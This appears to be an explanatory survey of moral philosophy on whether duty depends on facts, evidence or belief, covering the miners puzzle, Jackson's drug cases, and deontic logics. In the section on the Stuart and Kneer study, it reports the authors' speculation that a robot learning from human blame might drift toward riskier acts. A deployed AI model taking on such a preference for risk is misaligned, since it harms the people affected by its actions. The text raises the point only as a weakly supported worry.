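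Prichard and the later Ross would say that the advice soon becomes true, because it changes what the listener thinks. Kiesewetter considers a recent version of this reply, which compares the advice to telling a stranger "You want to go left at the light". The stranger doesn't want to go left until he hears this. Kiesewetter thinks anyone who makes this comparison concedes too much. Nobody gives directions to tell people what they already want, whereas the doctor asked what she ought to do and hoped for a true answer.

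Another reply is that the doctor and her colleague use "ought" in different senses. She is talking about what her evidence supports, and he is talking about what his supports. But then they aren't disagreeing when she says "I ought to give A" and he says "No, you ought to give B". It also wouldn't make sense for her to answer that he is right and she was mistaken, but that is just what she would say.

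Zimmerman accepts the awkward result. According to Spelman, Zimmerman holds that the adviser may have a duty to make his statement even though it is false. Kiesewetter (2018), in *What kind of perspectivism?*, finds this implausible and blames it on Zimmerman's decision to base duty on the agent's present evidence.

Kiesewetter's own reply is that what counts is the evidence available when the agent acts. By the time the doctor treats her patient, the colleague will have told her about B, so his advice is literally true when he gives it, partly because he gives it. Critics object that a person who knows B is the cure doesn't first consider whether his words will change the doctor's evidence. Kiesewetter answers that he can assume they will, just as he assumes without checking that she is alive, even though she couldn't have a duty to give B if she were dead.

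The cases where the information never reaches her are harder. If the colleague is out of earshot, Kiesewetter thinks the doctor ought to follow her own evidence, and that the colleague should agree on reflection, however much he regrets it. If he is within earshot but she distrusts him, she ought not to do as he says if she has good reason to think him a liar. But if he is reliable and her distrust is unreasonable, she is ignoring evidence she has, so she ought to do as he says. If he keeps the information to himself, she ought to give A, though it would be very misleading for him to tell her so, since people assume that an adviser speaks from the best information he can share.

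Spelman changes Graham's example to the same effect. In his version, you say nothing to Phoebe but judge that she is obliged to turn on the light. Your unspoken judgement can't affect her evidence, so only the fact-relative view makes it true, and Spelman doubts that it is. He imagines that Phoebe is looking after a lighthouse. Someone has secretly set all its clocks back an hour, and storm clouds hide the sun. She can't light the lamp early as a precaution, because it runs for only twelve hours and would go out before dawn. She checks the clocks regularly and lights the lamp at seven, thinking it is six, so it is hard to see what duty she has neglected.

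The argument from advice therefore gets much of its force from the fact that advice informs people. But Kiesewetter admits that his reply has a drawback. If the colleague had stayed silent, the doctor could still have correctly concluded that she ought to give A. So the colleague's advice doesn't strictly help her answer her question. Kiesewetter says it helps her with something else she cares about, the patient's recovery. The fact-relative view doesn't require this adjustment, which is a real advantage here.

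### Finding out afterwards

Ross's 1930 book contains a related argument, which Spelman quotes. Someone with partial knowledge thinks act A is his duty. If he came to know everything and saw that his duty was act B, Ross asks, wouldn't he say "act B was the right act for me to do"? Graham's 2010 article uses the same idea. When new information changes people's minds about their obligations, they think they have discovered what their obligations were all along, not that the obligations have changed.

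Dorsey (2012), in *Objective Morality, Subjective Morality and the Explanatory Question*, describes a court that relies on strong physical evidence and many trustworthy witnesses to convict Dave of murdering Roger. Years later, Miles confesses that he framed Dave. Dorsey expects those who punished Dave to say that they made the right decision on the evidence but still did the wrong thing. He concludes that there are two kinds of "ought" and that the kind that depends on the facts is more fundamental, because a decision based on good evidence deserves credit only as an attempt to do what is in fact right. He doesn't regard the example as conclusive.

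Spelman agrees with the philosopher Elinor Mason that the way people talk supports both sides. In another of Graham's cases, Luke, a doctor, has one syringe of medicine and one of poison, with their labels switched. Spelman thinks that if someone warned Luke just in time, he would be at least as likely to say that his obligation had changed as to say that he had been wrong about it before. Luke may well add that he nearly did something terrible, but he could be referring to what would have happened to the patient.

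Kiesewetter's account of timing also explains Luke's case. Because the warning comes before Luke acts, he can truly say that he was mistaken about what he ought to do. The account explains many ordinary cases in which people say they have discovered their duty, but not Dave's conviction, where the truth comes out long after the decision. Kiesewetter would have to say that the jurors did as they ought, since he denies that information they might gain years later can affect what they ought to have done.

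Spelman also replies that words such as "wrong" and "should" don't always concern moral obligation. He imagines Amanda, who sees smoke in a hotel and pulls the fire alarm. An evildoer has connected the alarm to a bomb, which kills several people, though the fire alone would have killed nobody. Afterwards people might say that she shouldn't have pulled it. But Spelman thinks she wouldn't say that she had violated a moral obligation, and that it would be false if she did. The word "violated" may suggest blame, but he thinks it would be just as implausible for a doctor in a similar case to say that she had failed to satisfy her obligations.

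That seems right about Amanda. The jurors are a harder case. They set out to punish Dave, who had done nothing, and he seems to have a complaint beyond bad luck, though his obvious complaint is against Miles.

### Wrong acts and blameworthy ones

Graham argues that Chen did something wrong in the light switch case but isn't to blame for it, though the natural response is that she did nothing wrong. He thinks blameless wrongdoing happens all the time. He assumes that a person is blameworthy when guilt, resentment or indignation would be an appropriate response to what they did. If I leave a party in your jacket because it looks exactly like mine, I have violated your right that I leave your property alone. But if I had no way of knowing the jacket was yours, indignation would be inappropriate, so I'm not to blame.

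An agent can even deserve blame for not performing a wrong act. Chen thinks that flipping the switch would help Gomez without harming anyone, so Graham says she would deserve blame for *not* flipping it, even though flipping it is wrong.

Graham credits Moore with the best-known use of this distinction. Moore drew it because he held that to say someone deserves blame is to say that it would be right to blame him. Blaming is a separate act, so whether it is right may depend on different things from whether the original act was right. For instance, blaming a person may do little good if he is unlikely to repeat the mistake.

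Spelman isn't persuaded by the jacket example. If I take a wrong turn on the way to a party, I have made a mistake, but not a moral one, and leaving in your jacket instead of mine might be the same kind of mistake. A defender of Graham will say that you have rights over your jacket, whereas nobody has a right that I turn left. But Spelman thinks it is just as plausible that I violate your right only if I believe I am taking your jacket, or have evidence that I am. He suggests testing this by asking whether I owe you compensation. If I find strange keys in the pocket, go straight back and swap the jackets, I seem to owe you nothing, although a defender can say that this is because I have an excuse.

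Owing compensation isn't a good test of whether someone failed in a duty. A hiker who breaks a cabin window to survive a storm should pay for the window, but few people would say she was wrong to break it. The same point weakens Ross's early argument about the careful sender who has to replace the lost book.

Spelman also denies that morality needs excuses. He says the law needs them because lawmakers can't write rules that are never too demanding, but the moral law is perfect. This assumes that a perfect moral law would never require an act that someone could blamelessly fail to do, which is the point at issue. A critic of fact-relative duty doesn't have to deny that morality needs excuses, since Zimmerman also rejects fact-relative duty and still leaves room for them.

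Graham also offered the reverse case, in which someone is to blame for doing what she ought to do. A man begs a woman to cut off his gangrenous leg, and she does it, but only because she wants to hurt him. Spelman replies that she is to blame for wanting to hurt him, not for cutting off the leg. That seems the better description.

The distinction between wrong acts and blameworthy ones therefore gives the fact-relative view a consistent answer about innocent mistakes. It also narrows the dispute. Spelman uses "morally best" for the act that is best given the facts, and says that people often fail to do what is morally best without breaking any obligation. He and Graham can agree that Chen isn't to blame and that it would have been better if she had left the switch alone. They disagree about whether to call her act wrong. As Graham uses the word, people can no longer tell from it how to treat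 Chen, and she couldn't have used it to decide what to do.

### Duties that nobody can identify

The most familiar objection to the view that duty depends on the facts is that morality is supposed to be practical, and a duty that a person can't identify doesn't help him decide what to do. Graham cites Fox's *Revisiting the Argument from Action Guidance* (2019) as a recent version of this argument, and replies that its supporters rarely explain what guidance would involve.

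He asks first who has to be able to use a moral theory. A small child with no concept of right and wrong can't use any theory, and neither can an adult who makes a logical slip every time he applies a principle. If these people don't count, the objector has to say who does, and why. It is also unclear what using a theory means. It can't mean that the theory always settles what to do, since no plausible theory settles whether to have orange juice or apple juice for breakfast.

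Graham then argues that people can use a fact-relative theory when they are uncertain. Suppose Lopez believes that she ought to do whatever produces the most happiness. She knows that pressing a button has a 50% chance of producing more happiness than doing nothing, and a 50% chance of having no effect. She can see that she should press it, because pressing can't turn out worse and might turn out better.

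Most choices aren't so easy, and for those Graham compares duty with self-interest. He imagines someone who cares only about his own well-being and becomes convinced that it consists in pleasure and the absence of pain. On this theory, how well off he is depends on his actual pleasures and pains, whatever he believes about them. He can still use the theory to make decisions, by estimating how pleasant each possible outcome would be and following a reasonable rule for choosing under risk. Graham sees no reason why a conscientious person can't do the same with a fact-relative theory of duty.

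One might object that the decision rule, rather than the theory of duty, then guides the agent. Graham answers that no theory guides anyone by itself. Even someone who thinks duty depends on belief needs logic to get from general principles to a particular act, and if we may add logic to a theory, we may also add a decision rule.

This answers the claim that fact-relative theories are useless, but a decision rule isn't quite like logic, because it may recommend an act that is wrong according to the theory, while logic only draws out what the theory already implies about a case. Kiesewetter uses this difference to strengthen the objection. A rational person intends to do what she thinks she ought to do, and a doctor sometimes knows that the cautious treatment isn't the best one available. If she thinks she ought to do what is in fact best, her view of duty will steer her away from the cautious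 treatment and towards a reckless gamble. Graham's comparison doesn't help, because a self-interested person doesn't think he has a *duty* to end up as well off as possible, so he can take the safe option without going against any belief about what he ought to do.

According to Kiesewetter, Thomson defended the fact-relative view for decades but argued in 2008 that, roughly, what people ought to do depends only on facts that some human being knows or could know. This change removes duties that nobody could ever discover, but it doesn't help a doctor when the only person who knows the answer is a stranger she can't identify.

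Some critics of the fact-relative view can't use this objection. Prichard admitted that his own view leaves people with duties they can't identify in borderline cases. One of Spelman's reasons for arguing that morality doesn't need excuses is that the purpose of the moral law, unlike that of ordinary law, "is not to guide action".

### What people say about ignorant humans and machines

Prichard thought ordinary people agreed with him about the driver at the junction, and Graham thinks they will agree with him about the jacket. Psychologists can test such claims. Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, recruited 614 people in the United States through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They dropped those who failed an attention check or answered in under 15 seconds, which left 513.

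Each participant read one of twelve versions of a story about Jarvis, who manages potato fields for a farming company and uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis is a human employee, a subcontracting company, or a robot with artificial intelligence that can make its own decisions, and either knows about the pollution or doesn't. Either a dry season leaves the groundwater badly polluted and many people suffer serious health problems, or heavy rain dilutes the fertiliser and nobody is harmed. Participants rated on a scale from 1 to 7 how wrong Jarvis's action was and how much blame Jarvis deserved.

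Stuart and Kneer found that ratings of wrongness and blame both depended mainly on what Jarvis knew. If ordinary thought followed the fact-relative view, blame should have depended mainly on what Jarvis knew, but wrongness should have depended mainly on the harm. Leaving out the variation due to other factors, knowledge accounted for about 19% of the variation in ratings of wrongness, and harm for under 2%. For blame, knowledge accounted for about 22%, and harm had no significant overall effect. When Jarvis knew about the pollution, the average rating of wrongness was above the midpoint of the scale even if it rained and nobody was hurt. When Jarvis didn't know, it was below the midpoint even if many people fell ill. Stuart and Kneer note that earlier studies of human agents also found that wrongness depends mostly on what the agent knew.

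This counts against Graham's suggestion that people naturally see innocent mistakes as wrong but blameless, and it supports Prichard's claim that ordinary thinking isn't fact-relative. It doesn't favour Prichard's view over the evidence-relative one, because the story doesn't specify whether an ignorant Jarvis overlooked evidence about the fertiliser. It also doesn't show that the fact-relative view is false, since most people might be mistaken about duty. Participants gave both ratings for a single story, and some may have treated "how wrong" as another way of asking about blame.

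People judged the robot by much the same standard as the human and the company. Ratings of wrongness didn't differ significantly overall between the three types of agent, and Jarvis's knowledge affected those ratings about equally for all three. Participants also didn't seem to think that a robot "knows" things only figuratively. Stuart and Kneer asked them how far they agreed that Jarvis knew about the pollution, "knew" about it in quotation marks, had information about it or was aware of it. Their preferences among these phrases didn't differ significantly between the robot, the human and the company.

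Blame was less uniform. Stuart and Kneer had expected people to blame the human most, the company less and the robot least. The company received about as much blame as the human, and the robot received somewhat less than the human in three of the four combinations of knowledge and harm, most clearly when people fell ill. Surprisingly, participants blamed a robot that knew about the pollution less when it caused harm than when rain prevented the harm. An ignorant robot also received less blame when it caused harm, but that difference wasn't statistically significant. Harm increased blame for an ignorant human or company.

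Stuart and Kneer favour the explanation that when a machine hurts someone, people look for a human who is really responsible, and that they have less need to when nobody is hurt. They admit that this is a guess. They also worry that a robot that learns from people's blame could gradually come to prefer riskier acts if it is blamed less when it does harm. That would be a serious fault in a training target, but the evidence for it is slight. It comes from a single story about fertiliser, and even for the robot that knew, the difference in blame only just reached statistical significance.

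## Cases where the agent should choose what it knows is not best

In most of the examples so far, the sensible act could also be the best one. Prichard's driver slows down because there may be traffic, and if there is, slowing down is in fact best. In 1991 the philosopher Frank Jackson described choices in which the agent knows that the sensible act is not the best one. Zimmerman thinks these cases refute the fact-relative view.

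### The drugs and the miners

Zimmerman adapted his story of Jill and the three drugs from one of Jackson's. Sepielli (2012) quotes the original in *Subjective Normativity and Action Guidance*. Jill has read the medical literature carefully. Drug A will very probably relieve her patient's skin complaint but won't completely cure it. One of drugs B and C will cure him completely and the other will kill him, but she has no way to tell which is which.

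Jackson doesn't put numbers on these outcomes, but suppose a complete cure is worth 100 points, partial relief 80, no change 0 and death −10,000. The *expected value* of an act is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If drug A is certain to bring partial relief, its expected value is 80. Drugs B and C each have an even chance of curing or killing, so the expected value of each is half of 100 plus half of −10,000, which is −4,950. Jill should plainly give A, although she knows that one of the other two drugs would be better.

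Donald Regan published a case with the same structure in 1980, and Kolodny and MacFarlane's *Ifs and Oughts* (2010) brought it wide attention. Ten miners are all in shaft A or all in shaft B, and the rescuers have no idea which. Floodwater is rising, and the rescuers have only enough sandbags to block one shaft. If they block one, all the water will run into the other and drown anyone there. If they block neither, both shafts will half fill and only the lowest miner will drown.

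| | Saved if miners are in A | Saved if miners are in B | Expected number saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block A | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Block B | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Block neither | 9 | 9 | 9 |

In the last column, the two shafts are equally likely. But the rescuers should block neither even if they are fairly confident about where the miners are. If the probability that the miners are in A is *p*, blocking A saves 10*p* miners on average, which is more than the nine saved by blocking neither only when *p* is above 0.9. (This assumes that the rescuers can't find out more before they choose.) Kolodny and MacFarlane think that most reasonable moral theories imply that the rescuers should block neither shaft in the original case, including theories that don't require maximising expected value.

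### What the cases count against

If duty depends on the facts, the rescuers ought to block whichever shaft the miners are in, and leaving both open is wrong. They can work this out without knowing where the miners are.

G. E. Moore had answers to simpler cases, but they don't help much here. He held that people can be justified in saying they ought to do something so long as this is probably true. As Kolodny and MacFarlane point out, this is no use to the rescuers, because there is no chance that leaving both shafts open is best. Moore could also say that a driver who speeds across an empty junction did nothing wrong but may still deserve blame. That explains how someone can deserve blame for an act that turned out to be right, but the rescuers would deserve praise for an act they knew was wrong.

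The cases also count against the compromise rule of doing whatever is most likely to be right in fact. According to Sepielli, Jackson was arguing against this rule, which he found in Peter Railton's work. Drug A has no chance of being the best drug, so on this rule Jill should pick B or C. In another of Jackson's cases, drug X has a 90% chance of curing the patient and a 10% chance of killing him, while drug Y has a 50% chance of curing him and no bad side effects. Drug X is more likely to be the right choice in fact, but on the points used above its expected value is 90 minus 1,000, or −910, while drug Y's is 50.

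Kolodny and MacFarlane take their explanation of the problem from Allan Gibbard. Facts about which act is best only rank the options, and a sensible choice also depends on how much better or worse they are. Suppose a driver comes to a blind junction with a small chance of a collision. If the danger were only a mud puddle, the probabilities and the ranking of the outcomes could be the same, but he wouldn't need to be nearly as careful.

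Maximising expected value takes these differences into account, but so do other rules, and Jackson's cases don't show which rule is right. A very cautious person who always picks the act with the least bad worst outcome would also give drug A, prefer Y to X and leave both shafts open. The two rules differ if the rescuers become 99% sure that the miners are in shaft A. Blocking shaft A then saves 9.9 miners on average, so it has the higher expected value, but the very cautious person would still block neither. Sepielli finds it very plausible that people ought to maximise expected value, but he doesn't want to make this true by definition, because whether people should be more averse to risk is a real question.

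### Zimmerman's evidence-relative view

Zimmerman first states his view roughly, saying that a person ought to do what is probably best. Jackson's cases show that this can't be quite right, so Zimmerman revises it to say that a person ought to do whatever gives her the "best prospect" of doing what suits her situation. He admits that the phrase could mislead, because it sounds like the rule he has just given up. He means the act that is most reasonable given the risks her evidence leaves open. He doesn't say whether this is always the act with the highest expected value.

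Zimmerman's own example is a doctor driving to a patient who needs help. Route A takes 30 minutes. One of routes B and C takes 25 minutes and the other takes two hours because of roadworks, but she doesn't know which is which. If she guesses between them, the journey will take 72.5 minutes on average. Zimmerman says she ought to take A, although she knows it isn't the fastest route. But if the patient will die unless she arrives within 25 minutes, he says she ought to take B or C.

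Zimmerman thinks this affects what the patient can claim from the doctor. Suppose she tosses a coin, takes route B and happens to arrive in 25 minutes. The patient will be relieved, but if he learns about the coin he can reasonably be angry, because she gambled recklessly with his health. In Zimmerman's view she violated his right, even though he got the quickest treatment possible. Similarly, the friend who lent Ross's sender a book has a right that the sender use the method most likely to return it, but no right that it arrive.

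The doctor's case also shows how Zimmerman differs from Prichard. If careful thought leaves her convinced, on no evidence, that route B is clear, Prichard would say she ought to take B, and Zimmerman would say A. Zimmerman accepts that duty is relative to the person in one way, since someone who knows the roadworks are on C ought to take B. But he thinks Ross and Prichard were wrong to infer from this that duty depends on the person's state of mind.

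He doesn't settle what makes evidence "available" to someone, though he calls this a very important question. If the doctor drove past a sign about the roadworks without reading it, it is unclear whether the sign is part of her evidence, and therefore unclear what she ought to do according to the view.

The evidence-relative view also faces a technical difficulty, because it seems to require the doctor to take route B, just as the fact-relative view does. She wants to take the fastest route, and nothing could give her a better prospect of doing that than taking it. The fastest route is B, and she is able to drive along it. Zimmerman replies that, at the most basic level, people are obliged to do only what they can do intentionally. The doctor can take route B intentionally, but she can't intentionally take the fastest route, because she doesn't know which it is. Kolodny and MacFarlane suggest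 a similar restriction for the miners. The rescuers can't choose to save all ten, because they don't know of any action that is sure to achieve it.

### Doing a small wrong knowingly

Defenders of fact-relative duty dispute the following argument, which Dorsey sets out in steps. A conscientious person wouldn't do something she knew was wrong. In the miners case, a conscientious person would leave both shafts open, even though she knows the facts require her to block one. So failing to do what the facts require isn't always wrong.

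The reply is to reject the first step. Dorsey quotes the philosopher Krister Bykvist, who argues that wrongs differ in size and that a conscientious person cares about the size. Leaving both shafts open is a small wrong, because one person dies whom the rescuers could have saved. Blocking the wrong shaft is a much greater wrong, because ten people die. Guessing therefore leads to five deaths on average, so someone who wants to do as little wrong as possible will leave both shafts open and accept one certain death. This way of choosing agrees with expected value whenever the agent's choice has no bearing on how likely each situation is. Graham can reply in much the same way, since he thinks a conscientious person can combine a fact-relative theory of duty with a reasonable rule for choosing under risk.

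Zimmerman denies that a conscientious person could deliberately do what she believes to be wrong, all things considered. His opponents can reply that the miners case casts doubt on this claim. Their position is consistent, but it gives "wrong" an odd role. On their view, a bystander who knew no more than the rescuers ought to urge them to do wrong, and the rescuers would deserve criticism if they took a chance on doing right.

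### Kolodny and MacFarlane on "if" and "ought"

Kolodny and MacFarlane focus mainly on a puzzle about reasoning. The rescuers accept that they ought to block neither shaft. They would also naturally say "If the miners are in A, we ought to block A" and "If the miners are in B, we ought to block B". They know the miners are in one or the other. It seems to follow that either they ought to block A or they ought to block B, which contradicts the first claim.

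Someone who thinks duty depends on the facts will give up the first claim. Someone who thinks it depends on what the agent knows will give up the two "if" claims and keep only weaker ones, such as "If we *know* that the miners are in A, we ought to block A". Kolodny and MacFarlane consider this a significant drawback, because we naturally make the original claims while deciding what to do, and find them perfectly acceptable until we notice the puzzle.

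They accept all the claims but reject the reasoning, specifically *modus ponens*, the rule that lets anyone who accepts "if P, then Q" and also accepts "P" conclude "Q". A shorter argument helps to show why they reject this rule and not another. The rescuers ought to block neither shaft, so it is not the case that they ought to block A. If the miners are in A, the rescuers ought to block A. Therefore the miners aren't in A. Something must be wrong with this argument, because the rescuers can't learn where the miners are just by reasoning about what they ought to do.

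On their account, "ought" is always relative to a body of information, which they represent as the set of possibilities it leaves open. Supposing that the miners are in A adds that to the information, and the rescuers then ought to block A. On the information they actually have, they ought to block neither shaft. The added information rules out some possibilities and also changes how the rest rank. On the rescuers' present information, a future in which both shafts stay open ranks above one in which they block A, but once they know that the miners are in A, it ranks below.

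To produce such a ranking, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz suggests scoring each possible future by the expected value of the act the agent performs in it. A future in which the rescuers happen to block the right shaft then scores only 5, although all ten miners survive, because blocking that shaft was a gamble. A future in which they block neither shaft scores 9.

Kolodny and MacFarlane give up modus ponens to solve the miners puzzle, and they argue that the rule fails elsewhere too. They borrow an example from Vann McGee about the 1980 US presidential election, in which Republican Ronald Reagan was running against Democrat Jimmy Carter, with another Republican, John Anderson, far behind. If a Republican wins, then if it isn't Reagan it will be Anderson. A Republican will win. Both premises were true, but modus ponens gives the conclusion that if Reagan doesn't win, Anderson will, which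 was false because Carter would have won. Charlow (2013), in *What we know and what to do*, argues that rejecting modus ponens seems to solve one version of the miners puzzle but doesn't address the puzzle itself. Philosophers are still proposing other accounts of how "ought" depends on information, as Caso (2025) does in *A Partition-Based Semantics for Deontic Modals*.

An account of what "ought" means doesn't by itself determine whose information fixes a person's duty, or what counts as information. Kolodny and MacFarlane assume that only knowledge counts as information, so two people who know the same things have the same duties even if their beliefs differ. They acknowledge that this is a substantive assumption, and Prichard would have rejected it.

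### A duty the agent knows about and should ignore

Muñoz and Spencer (2021) argue in *Knowledge of Objective ‘Oughts’* that people sometimes should not follow their fact-relative duties even when they know what these are. They reject the view that people need some other standard only when they don't know these duties. The miners case suggests that view, since rescuers who learned that the miners were in shaft A should of course block A.

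In Muñoz and Spencer's version, all 100 miners are in shaft A, but the lone rescuer thinks they are equally likely to be in either of the two shafts. Blocking neither shaft saves 90 miners for certain, while guessing which one to block saves 50 on average. She knows that, given the facts, she ought to block whichever shaft the miners are in. Muñoz and Spencer then add a principle called *monotonicity*: if a person ought to do one thing, and doing it involves doing another, she ought to do the other too. For example, if you ought to go to Paris, you ought to go to France. Blocking either A or B involves blocking a shaft, so the rescuer knows that she has a fact-relative duty to block a shaft. She could easily do it, but she shouldn't. The original puzzle showed that she should do something she knows to be wrong in the fact-relative sense, and this one shows that she should also ignore a fact-relative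 duty she knows she has.

*Monotonicity and Inadvisable Oughts* (2020), a blog post, recommends rejecting monotonicity. The principle has other apparent counterexamples. Jackson and Robert Pargetter imagine Professor Procrastinate, who ought to accept an invitation to review a book and then write the review. But if he accepts, he will never write it, which would be worse than declining, so perhaps he ought not to accept. Muñoz and Spencer reply that the miners case is different, because the fact-relative duty is what the rescuer should do given full knowledge, and with full knowledge she would block the right shaft. Anyone who rejects the principle here has to make the hard-to-believe claim that she ought to block shaft A, but that it isn't true that she ought to block a shaft.

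Another way out is to say that people should follow a known fact-relative duty only if it is fully specific, as "block shaft A" is and "block a shaft" isn't. Muñoz and Spencer think this is true but covers too few duties. They imagine 100 climbers trapped in cave C. The leader of a rescue team thinks the climbers are equally likely to be in cave C or cave D. If the team tries D first, 50 climbers will die before it reaches C. Another ten will die on the way down unless the team takes snowmobiles. The leader doesn't know which cave she ought to choose, but she knows that she ought to send snowmobiles. Clearly she should, even though "send snowmobiles" is no more specific than "block a shaft".

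They conclude that the two cases differ in the value of the acts. Snowmobiles save ten lives whichever cave the team tries first, whereas blocking a shaft may save everyone or no one. People should therefore act on what they know about how good their options are. Knowing that they have a fact-relative duty gives them no further guidance.

Muñoz and Spencer qualify even this in a note. Suppose the leader knows that she picks the empty cave 90% of the time when she sends snowmobiles, because she unconsciously wants to see them in empty caverns, but only half the time when she doesn't. Sending snowmobiles then leads to 45 deaths on average, and leaving them behind leads to 35. So it seems she should leave them behind, even though they would save ten lives whichever cave she picks.

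### Two senses of "ought"

Many philosophers respond to Jackson's cases by saying that both answers are right. In one sense of "ought" the rescuers ought to block the shaft the miners are in, and in another they ought to block neither. Dorsey and Sepielli work with a view of this kind, as Parfit did. Zimmerman objects that Jill would still have to ask which "ought" to act on. To answer him, a defender of two senses has to explain how they are related.

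Dorsey thinks Jackson's cases show that definitions like Parfit's don't work. Under these definitions, an act is wrong in the belief-relative sense when it would be wrong if the agent's beliefs were true. The rescuers' beliefs are incomplete but not false, and leaving both shafts open is in fact the wrong choice. So under these definitions, leaving them open is also wrong in the belief-relative sense, even though it is what the rescuers should do.

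Dorsey connects the two senses through reasons for acting. He weights each possible fact by how strong a reason it would be if true, and one simple version of his theory multiplies this weight by the agent's confidence in the fact. Suppose a driver who is late for a meeting comes to a crossing and is 70% confident that no pedestrian is there. A pedestrian would be a reason of weight 0.8 to slow down, and an empty crossing would be a reason of weight 0.2 to keep going. Adjusted for his confidence, the reason to slow down is 0.3 × 0.8, or 0.24, and the reason to keep going is 0.7 × 0.2, or 0.14, so he ought to slow down although he believes that nobody is there. If he were 90% confident, the results would be 0.08 and 0.18, and he could keep going. The weights are invented, as Dorsey says, but the example shows how facts about what matters can determine what an uncertain person ought to do.

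On Sepielli's simpler account, a person ought, in the sense that takes account of uncertainty, to do whatever would be her best *try* at doing what is in fact valuable. He says "valuable" rather than "best" because the best try at doing the best thing would be the act most likely to be best, and that rule fails in Jackson's cases. Value comes in degrees, so a good try at doing something valuable can be an act that is certain to be slightly worse than the best one available. For example, the best way to try to make money on the stock market isn't to put everything into the stock that might rise most.

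This partly answers Zimmerman, because on Sepielli's account the two senses don't compete. If a millionaire offers to give $1,000 to a charity of my choice and I am certain which one I have most reason to choose in the fact-relative sense, I choose it. It would be strange to then ask what I ought to do in the other sense. I need that other sense only when I am consciously uncertain, and then I use it to decide how to pursue the same value that the fact-relative sense is about. So Jill should give drug A, and it isn't conflicting advice to say that another drug would have been right in the fact-relative sense.

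Kolodny and MacFarlane argue that two senses of "ought" are not enough. Suppose an adviser doesn't know where the miners are but knows more than the rescuers about how water moves. He knows that blocking A will lose exactly one miner, while either of the other choices will save all ten if the miners are in one shaft and drown all ten if they are in the other. He tells the rescuers, "No, you ought to block shaft A." His "ought" is relative to his own information, because he knows that blocking A isn't best given all the facts, and on the rescuers' information they should block neither shaft. We could easily invent advisers with other information, each needing another sense of "ought", and Jackson called this an "annoying profusion of oughts".

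Sepielli accepts that there are many senses of "ought", including one for what a person believes, another for her evidence, and others for different kinds of probability. Suppose James is playing a fairground game, and the public evidence shows that the best throw is off the side wall. He wrongly thinks the ball doesn't bounce, so he throws straight at the hole. His throw is a good try given what he believes but a poor one given the evidence.

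Jill could now ask which of *these* senses to use. Sepielli answers that one of them is the most basic for someone who is deciding. People use it when they think "It will probably rain, so I ought to take an umbrella." He says that "probably" here expresses the speaker's confidence without reporting it, just as "It is raining" expresses a belief without being about that belief. Prichard similarly remarked that "probably" expresses a state of mind. But Sepielli doesn't infer that the person's duty depends on her state of mind, because she is thinking about the rain and not about herself.

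That seems a good description of deciding, but it doesn't settle the dispute between Prichard and Zimmerman. An onlooker, unlike the person deciding, can separate what is probable from what that person thinks is probable. If James were a surgeon rather than a man at a fair, the onlooker would want to know whether he had done what he ought to have done. Sepielli would say yes in one sense and no in another, and Zimmerman would insist that only one of those answers is about the surgeon's obligation.

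Sepielli also mentions a regress problem for every view that says people need a rule for uncertain situations. Someone may be unsure whether to maximise expected value or to be more cautious. She may then need another rule for that uncertainty, and may be unsure about that rule too. He thinks philosophers can solve the problem, but only with a better account of how such rules guide action.

### Logics of the two oughts

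Some logicians have defined these two kinds of "ought" exactly, partly because they hope to use automated proof to test how AI systems behave. *A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2019) uses *stit* logic, short for "sees to it that", which represents time as a tree whose branches are the different ways events could go. At each moment, an agent's action narrows the set of branches that are still possible. Each complete branch is assigned a number for how good it is.

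The first "ought" depends on how actions compare by their actual results. One action beats another if none of its possible outcomes is worse than any outcome of the other, and the reverse isn't true. The agent ought to bring about whatever all the unbeaten actions have in common. The second "ought" depends on the same comparison in every situation that the agent can't distinguish from the real one, so an action beats another only if it does at least as well in all of them.

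Ramírez Abarca and Broersen apply the two definitions to three bets devised by the philosopher John Horty. Someone has hidden a coin, and the agent can bet on heads, bet on tails or not bet.

| | Right guess | Wrong guess | No bet | Duty given the facts | Duty given what the agent can't rule out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First bet | €10 | €0 | €5 | Guess right | No duty either way |
| Second bet | €10 | €0 | €10 | Guess right or don't bet | Don't bet |
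| Third bet | €10 | €0 | €0 | Guess right | Bet on one side or the other |

In the first bet, the agent knows that it has a fact-relative duty to gamble, because one of the two guesses is sure to be better than not betting. This is Muñoz and Spencer's puzzle with coins instead of shafts. Under the second "ought", the agent has no such duty. In the second bet, the second "ought" also implies that the agent shouldn't gamble, which is sensible and doesn't follow from the first "ought". In the third bet, the agent knows that it has a fact-relative duty to win, but knowing this doesn't help, because it doesn't know how to win.

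Ramírez Abarca and Broersen want the second "ought" to meet three conditions:

- In situations that the agent can't tell apart, it must be able to knowingly do the same things.
- If the agent ought to do something, it must be able to do it knowingly. The duty to win the third bet fails this test, as a duty to save all ten miners would.
- If the agent ought to do something, it must know that it ought to.

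They don't discuss the miners case, but their second "ought" gives no answer to it. Blocking neither shaft saves nine miners in both situations, but blocking A saves ten in one of them, so neither act is better in both. An agent that goes only by what it can't rule out would treat a one-in-a-million chance the same way as an even one. The logic needs probabilities to get the right answer.

Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2021), in *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility*, use an example from the film *The Verdict*. An anaesthetist has a patient who needs urgent surgery. The anaesthetic is safe on an empty stomach and deadly after a recent meal. The patient has just eaten, but because of a mistake in the chart, she believes there is a 90% chance that his stomach is empty. Giving the anaesthetic is worth 1 if his stomach is empty and −1 if it is full, and withholding it is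 worth 0. Giving it therefore has an expected value (or expected utility) of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Given the facts, she ought to withhold the anaesthetic. Given what she can't rule out, she has no duty either way. By expected value, she ought to give it. She does, and the patient dies. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen think that her doing what she ought to do by expected value is a good reason to excuse her.

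None of these three "oughts" guarantees another. In one variant of the example, the anaesthetist ought to give the anaesthetic according to the comparison by possibilities but ought to withhold it according to expected value. This can happen only because the logic allows her probabilities to depend on which act she is performing, as they did for the leader who tended to send snowmobiles to the wrong cave.

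The expected-value "ought" also meets the conditions about ability and knowledge. The anaesthetist doesn't know whether she ought in fact to give the anaesthetic, but she knows that she ought to by expected value, and she can knowingly do it. This makes the expected-value "ought" much easier to follow than a fact-relative duty. But she can be sure of it only because the probabilities are her own and the logic assumes that she knows what follows from them. By contrast, a person can be wrong about her evidence-relative duty, in Zimmerman's sense, because she can misread her evidence.

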